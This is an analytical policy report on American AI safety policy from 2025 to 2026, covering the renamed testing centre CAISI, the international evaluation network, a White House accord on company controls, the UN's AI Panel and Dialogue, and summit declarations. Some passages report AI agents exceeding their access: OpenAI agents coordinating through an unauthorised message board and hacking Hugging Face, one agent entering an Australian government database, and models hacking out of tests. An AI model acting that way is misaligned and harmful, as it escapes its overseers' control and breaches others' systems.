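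The centre was also small, receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Without the equivalent figure for US AISI, the low budget is poor evidence of a cut, but it limits how many models CAISI can test thoroughly. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. In June the House science committee advanced a Republican bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI thus had support in Congress and the industry while the administration was weakening it.

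The same month, reports emerged that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Transformer reports the halt as fact. Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about the reports on 26 June. He noted that they came soon after Trump's 2 June executive order on AI innovation and security, which gave instructions to the treasury secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, among others.

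The halt cannot have been complete at first, since the assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on NIST's website four weeks after Budd's letter. Perhaps officials made an exception for a joint project with Britain, or for Chinese models. But CAISI did stop publishing some kinds of finding. In August Khanna asked why it no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which had been a prominent part of its first DeepSeek evaluation (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026)). This omission is hard to explain as a concession to American developers, who would benefit from such findings. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

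By then it had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's new word for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring more money and influence. The arrangement remains uncertain because the officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions. Publishing the center's results would be the best protection against interference, because outside researchers could check them.

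There are legitimate reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model builds a cyberattack, for example, could help an attacker. But the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 contained scores, prices and a statistical method, with little that an attacker could use.

### Continued membership of the international network

The United States remained in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes after January 2025. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, where they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed the change on 9 December. The United States had been the network's first chair, and Britain now became coordinator. All ten founding members were still listed.

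The British government said the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with the technology. It did not mention American pressure. The name suits an administration that had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier, but Britain had dropped the word as well, so Washington may not have needed to insist. The network's founding mission statement was about a common approach to AI safety. The aim expressed in the new name is only better measurement, which governments worried about losing control of AI can support alongside those worried about losing sales to China.

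NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) uses the AI Action Plan's terms to describe CAISI's aims in the network. It also credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, when CAISI did not yet have that name. The administration was evidently happy to take credit for a multilateral project it had inherited from Biden.

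The network also produced more than it had under its old name. In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated tests of AI models, which drew on CAISI's draft guidance. They met in Seoul in July and completed their first full document on good practice, again building on NIST's work. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping proper logs. Such advice is useful because small differences in method can change a model's score, as the network's first joint test showed.

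Three members published essays alongside it, and two are relevant to CAISI's situation. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as data on chemical or biological weapons. A general ban on publishing would withhold much more than that. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to begin by asking what decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. The public does not know the answers for most of CAISI's tests of American models.

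The network did not take on the harder task of setting the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had discussed in Seoul. Its guidance helps people measure a model's abilities but leaves governments and companies to decide how to respond. American membership is real cooperation, but it does not commit anyone to act on a bad result.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page agreement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

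Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length from the text that the White House posted:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
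2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The first layer restores part of what had been dropped from CAISI's mandate. "Alignment" roughly means that a model does what its developers intend, and a model that hacks its way out of a test has escaped their control, at least for a while. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents by then. Fifteen months after the Commerce Department published a list of risks that omitted loss of control, the White House had accepted that American companies needed to guard against a form of it.

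However, it gave that job to the companies. None of the four layers includes a government tester, and the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing would play if companies were also hiring their own evaluators. The companies can dismiss those evaluators or limit what they see.

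The administration set deadlines when its AI task force met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes most of the deadlines from the White House statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes another passage, on technical controls.

| Date | What the companies are to do |
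|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they should not access |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

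These steps are more precise than anything governments promised at Bletchley or Seoul. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor on time, though it will be much harder for them to tell whether the auditor is any good. The auditor requirement partly addresses Wang and colleagues' criticism that nobody monitored the 2023 White House commitments. But the accord's four layers do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, or specify how bad a finding must be before a company has to hold back a model. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

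As a substitute for multilateral commitments, the accord has the advantage of covering most of the companies that build the leading models. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer. Other governments have no part in the accord and no right to see the auditors' findings, although their citizens use the same models. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops. American legislators would decide whether to do so, which is how Kratsios says AI rules should be made.

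The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend policy on cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York, told the Associated Press that such appointments turn model safety into a matter of national security, to be handled with discretion and secrecy. Secrecy would suit work on cyberweapons, but it would make it even harder to tell how well the government tests American models.

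### What the record cannot settle

Much of the United States' AI safety work survived the AI Safety Institute's change of name to CAISI. The evidence includes the five testing agreements, the joint assessment with Britain in July 2026, and almost two years of continued membership in the network. However, the mandate lost some of its subjects, and a year later the centre reportedly stopped publishing, which left the public with much less information about its work. The halt in publishing probably did more damage than the renaming.

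The administration's own claim, that national testing can protect people without international rules, remains unproven. Transformer concluded that American vetting has "little influence over real outcomes", and no public case shows CAISI causing a company to delay or withhold a model. Such cases may exist behind confidentiality agreements. Five kinds of information would help to settle the matter:

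- staff numbers and budgets for each year since 2024, to show whether the testing capacity shrank after the renaming or was always this small;
- a list of the American models that CAISI tested before release, with how long its staff had and how much access they got;
- any changes that developers made because of those tests, including delays;
- the terms of the renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which would show whether tests for deception and loss of control continued;
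- the instruction to stop publishing, with the name of the official who gave it and the reasons.

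## Did American opposition stop the United Nations process?

American opposition did not stop the UN's work on AI. The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, and in February 2026 it appointed the Panel's members, although the United States voted against the appointments. By late September 2026 the Panel had published a preliminary report and a brief on AI agents, and the Dialogue had held its first full session in Geneva. It is much less clear whether either body has changed what any government or company does.

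### Two bodies with no power to make rules

Both ideas came from an advisory group that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up in 2023. Its 39 members included technology executives, officials and academics from countries such as the United States, Russia and Japan, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. In September 2024 the group recommended a scientific panel, like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's findings. Governments accepted both proposals the same month in the Global Digital Compact, and Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, as CSIS recounts.

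The resulting resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets these terms:

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts in a personal capacity, for three years, with at most two of any nationality | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Task | Summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share good practice |
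| Output | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus briefs on particular subjects | A summary by the two co-chairs of each session |
| Meetings | Up to two updates a year to the General Assembly | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |

"Non-prescriptive" means the Panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. The Panel reviews other people's research, and the resolution does not ask it to test models. Neither body can pass a rule, ban a model, inspect a developer, demand data or impose a penalty. Their remit also excludes military AI.

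Kratsios's phrase "centralized control" therefore describes neither body. It makes more sense as a fear of what they might become, and some of their supporters do want international bodies to do more. Guterres has called for global regulatory frameworks, which neither body can create. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chairs the Dialogue, hoped that Geneva would be AI's "San Francisco moment", apparently a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945 (EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026).

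One provision of the resolution could lead to something firmer. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, are to consult governments and "agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

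Common understandings would not be law. Governments also have to agree on them, so American diplomats who took part could resist wording they disliked. If the United States stays away, other countries will write the text.

### From consensus to rejection in a month

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' official meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports no American statement on AI, though it may have left one out. The American representative was present, however, and willing to object to other texts. That morning she demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

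Allowing the resolution to pass did not mean the United States supported it. But the administration's AI Action Plan, published a month earlier, had complained about international bodies, and the administration could easily have asked for a vote on this resolution too. Officials may have thought the terms too weak to be worth fighting, or their position may have hardened over the following weeks. CSIS points out that when the United States refused to sign in Paris, its officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance.

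American negotiators might have helped weaken the terms, but other disagreements could explain them just as well. According to CSIS, many Western governments wanted an independent panel chosen on merit, while many developing countries stressed sovereignty and wanted states to shape the panel. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries), told the Assembly that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations.

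On 24 September, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a Security Council debate on AI at which Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected centralised control and global governance. Many other speakers wanted more international rules, especially for weapons. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Panama wanted a global framework for transparency and accountability, and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism".

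Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told the Council that any agreement on AI has to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other. He said researchers were working on software and hardware to make this possible (United Nations). Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue is responsible for verification.

The Dialogue's launch meeting followed the next day. CSIS reports that the United States was absent but that Microsoft and Meta took part. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, talked about helping poorer countries catch up, while Meta urged other governments to follow the American AI Action Plan. Klare (2025) notes in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that this meeting dealt with social, economic and scientific questions and left military ones aside, so the American boycott began with the milder of the two events.

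### The vote of 12 February 2026

Guterres sent the Assembly a list of 40 names for the Panel, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

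The Assembly had agreed six months earlier to create the Panel and was now deciding who would sit on it. The American representative nevertheless objected to the Panel's "establishment" as well as its composition. She called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

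Ukraine supported the Panel and had joined an EU statement welcoming it, but abstained because it objected to the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine said that he had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The UN's summary gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. The United States was therefore the only country reported to have objected to the Panel itself.

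The 72 missing votes are harder to interpret. A delegation may be absent, may prefer not to take sides, or may have lost its vote over unpaid dues. It is fairly normal for many members not to vote: 59 cast no vote on the Commonwealth of Independent States text in August. The 117 votes for the Panel came from about 61% of the membership, but nothing suggests that the countries that cast no vote shared the American view. The news agency AP reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, alongside Russia and China.

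Lauren Lovelace of the US mission to the UN said that the United States would not hand authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". She also complained about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel.

The worry about influence has some basis, since Russian and Chinese experts sit on the Panel and Ukraine doubted the independence of one of them. But these experts are a small minority. China has two members, the most any country can have, and so does the United States, with Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The Panel also has no authority over AI, although a biased report could still mislead governments that trusted it.

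On transparency, the resolution required an open call with published criteria, and more than 2,600 people applied. Two UN agencies and the UN's technology office reviewed the applications. The Assembly then had to accept or reject the whole list, so a government with doubts about one member had no good way to register them. Britain supported the Panel and asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The United States could have asked for the same without opposing the Panel.

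No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the American vote counts the same as any other member's. The United States put its opposition on the record by requesting a recorded vote, but it could not have stopped the appointments without the support of many other governments.

### Geneva and the Panel's first reports

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. About 1,500 delegates attended, according to *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 每经网. The agenda had four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, help for countries that lack AI capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

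The organisers had consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to EIN Presswire's release, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety highest. Governments will negotiate the common understandings in 2027, so their priorities affect what the Dialogue can do for AI safety. Every state has an equal seat in the Dialogue and most lack access to AI, so it will probably spend much of its time on access.

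American companies were again on the programme. Hindustan Times' *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not* listed Smith of Microsoft and Yossi Matias, the head of Google Research, among the participants. The UN's opening release does not mention the American government, so it does not show whether Washington sent anyone.

The Panel, which Bengio chairs with the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, published its first output, a preliminary report, a week before the session. The report outlined trends in AI and warned that safeguards could not keep pace with the growth in capabilities. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, had written that the first annual report would come at Geneva. It is unsurprising that the Panel produced only a preliminary one, since its members had been in office for less than five months.

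The Panel's next publication, issued in September, was a more specific brief on AI agents that act against their developers' intentions. It described how the OpenAI agents behind the July break-out had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The brief came out as world leaders were arriving for the General Assembly, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

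That was fast for a UN body, and governments urgently needed to understand the subject. But OpenAI itself had disclosed the attack in July, so the Panel explained a known incident to a wider audience. It could not have uncovered an incident that a company had kept secret.

### The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. It had discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject fell within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation reports that on the same day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government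 database of health statistics.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the Council. Altman said that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments would have to cooperate internationally (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). The day before, an OpenAI executive had told reporters that Altman would ask for benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do and how good companies' safeguards are.

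Amodei called AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today", in a speech that Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes. His requests were more detailed than Altman's. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he wanted:

- agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons;
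- common standards for testing models;
- better ways to evaluate models and verify compliance;
- international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents.

None of these requires a global regulator. Governments could agree on a ban or a reporting system and leave each country to enforce it, much as Kratsios says national governments should regulate AI. At the meeting, Kratsios opposed a global regulator but accepted international cooperation to share good practice, which could include testing methods. He and Amodei are further apart on verification and incident reporting, because both would oblige countries to reveal things they might prefer to hide.

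The executives disagreed about where the danger lay. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said the attack on his company had made him more confident in open models. He argued that attacks may increasingly come from companies' closed systems, while defenders will rely on open and affordable tools. If he is right, an international agreement restricting the release of open models could weaken the defenders it was meant to help.

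The speeches suggest that American opposition had not isolated the UN from the industry. Two leading American developers went to the UN to ask for international cooperation one day after Trump had spoken there against global control of AI. However, they did not commit there to giving the UN's experts access to their models, and the UN cannot require it.

The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind all UN members, but the United States, as a permanent member, can veto them. The September meeting was a briefing and did not test that veto. Some members have already worked around the lack of agreement. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI and international security that four of the Council's fifteen members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued on 31 December 2025.

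### Was AI singled out?

The United States opposed a good deal of UN business in this period, and some of its reasons had nothing to do with AI. Its record on six decisions of the General Assembly and its disarmament committee looks like this:

| Date | Decision | American position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Terms for the Panel and the Dialogue | Let the text pass by consensus |
| 26 August 2025 | Cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States | Asked for a vote and cast the only vote against (114 to 1, with 19 abstentions) |
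| Autumn 2025 | Military AI | Opposed |
| Autumn 2025 | Security of information and communications technology | Joined the consensus, but rejected parts of the report behind it |
| 12 February 2026 | Members of the Panel | Asked for a vote and voted against |
| 12 February 2026 | An American and a Mexican member for the UN's inspection unit | Let the appointments pass without a vote |

The American objection covered military as well as civilian AI. The resolution on military AI came before the First Committee. The United States' *Explanation of vote* said that the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American soldiers, and that deciding AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty. The objection was partly about the venue, since the United States said it welcomed talks with other countries on the subject outside the UN.

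The United States was also retreating from multilateral commitments more generally. A second US *Explanation of vote*, on regional disarmament, lists sixteen draft resolutions and says the United States dissociated itself from parts of them over language on gender, the Pact for the Future or the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. In January 2025, Trump had also ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

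The AI resolution was tied to two things the United States was rejecting elsewhere, the Pact for the Future and the Sustainable Development Goals. The Panel and the Dialogue come from the Global Digital Compact, which is an annex to the Pact, and under the resolution the Dialogue should help AI contribute to the Goals. An administration that disliked those texts would have had reasons to dislike the new bodies even if it had no view on AI.

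A general dislike of the UN does not fully explain American opposition to its work on AI. Cybersecurity is the best comparison, because the United States accepted a continuing UN process on it, the Global Mechanism, while insisting that the process be inexpensive and complaining about references to gender and the development goals. In October 2025, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) even urged UN members to keep promoting a secure cyberspace through the First Committee. The same statement called UN efforts to control AI counterproductive.

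Both subjects involve fast-moving technology, American companies and Chinese rivals. The administration most likely treated them differently because it regards AI as the main contest with China and does not want other countries to have a say in it. Its representative told the Assembly in February that AI and similar technologies "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". The administration was already retreating from much of the UN, but it went further on AI than its general complaints about the UN would explain.

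### What the bodies can do without the United States

Money is the least serious obstacle. The Panel and the Dialogue have no large budget for Washington to cut, and other governments can help directly, as Spain did when it offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting. But both depend on staff from the UN secretariat, and the United States is its largest assessed contributor, so a general shortage of American money would affect them too. The resolution also invites companies to contribute. If AI developers became important donors, people might doubt the Panel's independence, though the resolution requires contributions to be public.

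The Panel can only summarise existing research, and most of the leading models are American, so it relies on what American companies, academics and officials choose to publish. CAISI reportedly stopped publishing its findings on frontier models, which probably hurt the Panel more than the American vote against its members did.

The Panel had earlier work to build on. Bengio already led the International AI Safety Report, for which more than 100 experts review similar evidence with the backing of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The Panel mainly adds a wider audience, because it answers to an assembly in which every country has a seat. That could be valuable to a government with few AI experts of its own.

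The American absence hurts the UN process most by limiting its access to developers. An outside group that wants to study a model before its release, or learn about an accident, needs either the company's consent or a government that can compel the company to cooperate. The UN cannot compel companies, and the US government, which is best placed to compel American developers, rejects the UN's role. Companies could still cooperate voluntarily, as several do with CAISI.

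CSIS predicted in September 2025 that American rejection would substantially reduce the Dialogue's relevance in the near term. A year later, that looks about right for the Dialogue's influence on decisions, but not for how much attention AI gets at the UN. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to UN figures that the Center on International Cooperation cites. Yet there is still no clear public case of a government changing a law, or a developer changing a model, because of the Panel or the Dialogue. It may be too early to expect one, since the Dialogue has met in full only once.

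The evidence that China is filling the gap left by the United States is also weak so far. China's representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and the theme is prominent in the Dialogue, but most developing countries want the same thing for their own reasons. Its prominence is therefore poor evidence of Chinese control. The Panel's first two publications were about weak safeguards and misbehaving agents, which are closer to what Bengio has warned about for years than to what China requested.

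The United States will have more influence over the choice of the UN's next leader than it had over the Panel. Guterres is stepping down after a decade, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a critical moment for AI governance. The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The new secretary-general will oversee the staff who support both bodies and, if the Assembly keeps the present terms, will propose the Panel's next 40 members when the current members' terms end in February 2029.

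## Did it change what the summit declarations say?

The summit declarations changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, but only some of the changes followed the American turn. Passages on catastrophic harm, loss of human control and thresholds for severe risk had disappeared by the Paris summit of February 2025, and drafting for that summit began before Trump took office. References to the UN, inclusion and sustainability remained in the Paris text but were missing from the New Delhi Declaration a year later, as was the word "safety". American pressure probably explains much of what disappeared after Paris, although no published draft shows who asked for the changes.

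### Four declarations compared

The table compares only texts that governments signed, not speeches, company pledges or working papers. The Seoul column combines the leaders' declaration, its annex and the ministers' statement. "None" means a text does not mention the subject in any wording. The Bletchley and Seoul entries are based on copies that the UK and Australian governments published, the Paris entries on the final statement, and the New Delhi entries on the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

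| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, disinformation, bias, loss of privacy | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade oversight | Threats to information integrity, market concentration | None, only "potential security aspects" |
| Catastrophic harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks" | None | None |
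| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Deception of humans, and copying or adapting without permission | None | None |
| Duties on developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | The same responsibility, with safeguards such as human oversight | Nothing new, but a note of earlier voluntary commitments | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Testing | Evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing | Shared guidelines and outside evaluations | None | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
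| Risk thresholds | Optional national categories of risk | Governments help to identify thresholds, with proposals before Paris | None | None |
| The UN | The Sustainable Development Goals only | The 2024 General Assembly resolution, the Global Digital Compact and the UN's advisory group | The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | None |
| Sovereignty | Policies may differ with "national circumstances" | Each government sets frameworks in its own jurisdiction | Countries should own their transition strategies | "Respecting national sovereignty" |
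| United States signed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom signed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China signed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of the content on severe risk disappeared between Seoul and Paris. By New Delhi there was little of it left to remove.

In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15, 14, 6 and 0 references to "AI safety" in the four declarations. They seem to have counted more than that exact phrase, since the body of the Bletchley Declaration contains "AI safety" only four times and "safety" twelve times. The zero for New Delhi is correct either way, and that declaration also lacks the words "risk", "harm" and "governance".

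The New Delhi Declaration was less substantial than some press coverage suggested. Free Malaysia Today (2026) reported that it "struck a cautious tone" on dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration names none of them. The signatories wrote only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

The United States, Britain and China all accepted the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm, so the presence of rivals does not by itself explain the later vagueness. The number of countries involved might help explain it, since only 28 took part at Bletchley and about three times as many endorsed the New Delhi text. India had also accepted detailed language on risk, at Bletchley and again in Seoul, where its minister joined the statement on weapons and loss of control.

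### The American signature in New Delhi

The five-day AI Impact Summit ended on 20 February 2026. It was the first in the series held in a developing country, and India organised it around seven subjects, each with its own working group. On the final day, Kratsios told delegates that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States also signed a separate declaration with India that day, promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to the Oman Observer.

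India was expected to release the summit declaration on Friday but held it back to collect more signatures. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 governments and organisations had signed and that he hoped to pass 80 (Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*). When the text came out on Saturday, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it (Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). The United States was one of them. Singh and colleagues counted 92 endorsing countries by the end of April.

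Kratsios's speech and the American signature are easy to reconcile, because a government could reject every form of global governance and still sign the declaration. It creates no international body and calls for no common rules. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times, and the signatories merely "take note" of most of the summit's products, such as a charter on access to AI.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggested that the endorsement might reveal some American openness to voluntary cooperation. The endorsement does show that the administration would join a large multilateral text, which was in doubt after Paris, but it gives little indication of what the administration would accept if a text required something of it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, was more critical, telling the news agency AFP that wide endorsement,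 "especially from the US", showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

Washington also had diplomatic reasons to sign. India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, on the sidelines of the summit. Nolan (2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*) saw this as a sign of warmer relations after a dispute over Indian purchases of Russian oil. Refusing to sign would have embarrassed a host that the administration was courting. If that was the main reason, the signature is weaker evidence about the wording.

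Britain's return is harder to reconcile with what it said in Paris. The New Delhi text has nothing on global governance and one vague sentence on security, so both of Britain's complaints about the Paris statement apply to it at least as well. Either Britain had lowered its standards, or it had reasons in 2025 that it did not state.

### What changed after the draft of 10 February

Ten days before Kratsios spoke, EU officials circulated a draft of the declaration to member governments (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The final text is almost identical, with no changes of substance. India corrected some spelling and grammar, added a comma, removed a blank space for the number of countries, and replaced placeholder endorsers ("A", "B", "C") with real names.

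Negotiations over the wording must therefore have finished by 10 February, and nothing American officials did at the summit changed the declaration. But the draft is marked "revised" on its cover page, so there was at least one earlier version.

The declaration's section titles differ from the names of the working groups, which gives some idea of what had changed by then. Singh and colleagues list one group on inclusion and another called "Safe and Trusted AI". The matching sections are called "Access for Social Empowerment" and "Secure and Trusted AI". The second group had also proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools, which appears in the declaration as the "Trusted AI Commons".

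DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that negotiators renamed the Commons during the talks. The consultancy points out that "inclusivity" is missing from the declaration, although it was a central theme of Modi's speech. It says some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure", but does not say whose pressure or how it knows. The new names were all in the draft of 10 February, so any such pressure came earlier.

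### The companies' separate commitments

India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which thirteen developers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI. The companies made two voluntary promises:

- to publish anonymous, aggregated findings on how people use their AI systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity;
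- to improve how they test their systems in under-represented languages and cultures.

These promises contain nothing comparable to the safety frameworks and risk thresholds that companies had promised in Seoul.

Nolan's article calls them "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates their connection to safety. Testing in more languages is somewhat relevant to safety, because safeguards that work in English may fail in a language that a developer has hardly tested. Publishing usage data mainly contributes to economics.

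Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist who chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, defended the data promise in an interview with Carnegie India (Singh and Ravindran (2026), in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*). He argued that governments cannot make sensible policy on jobs and AI until someone measures how people use it. He considers job displacement a safety issue too, because he does not think AI is ready to act without people. According to the interview's automatic transcript, two companies declined to sign even these light commitments.

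Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, said the promises did not address how companies assess risks before deployment or "hold each other accountable when things go wrong" (LatestLY). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that participants had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell saw the existence of any commitments as a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

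The commitments are poor evidence of American influence, because India announced them and their focus on usage data and language testing fits India's own interest in bringing AI to people whom existing products serve badly.

### Evidence of American pressure

The main evidence is that the New Delhi Declaration closely matches the objections American officials reportedly raised in Paris. It does not mention existential risk, the UN or diversity, and it does not contain the words "inclusive" or "sustainable".

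The United States had accepted most of this language under Biden. In Seoul, the leaders called for "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and environmentally sustainable technology, and made inclusivity one of three main goals, with safety and innovation. The same ideas appeared in the Paris statement and disappeared only after an American government objected to them.

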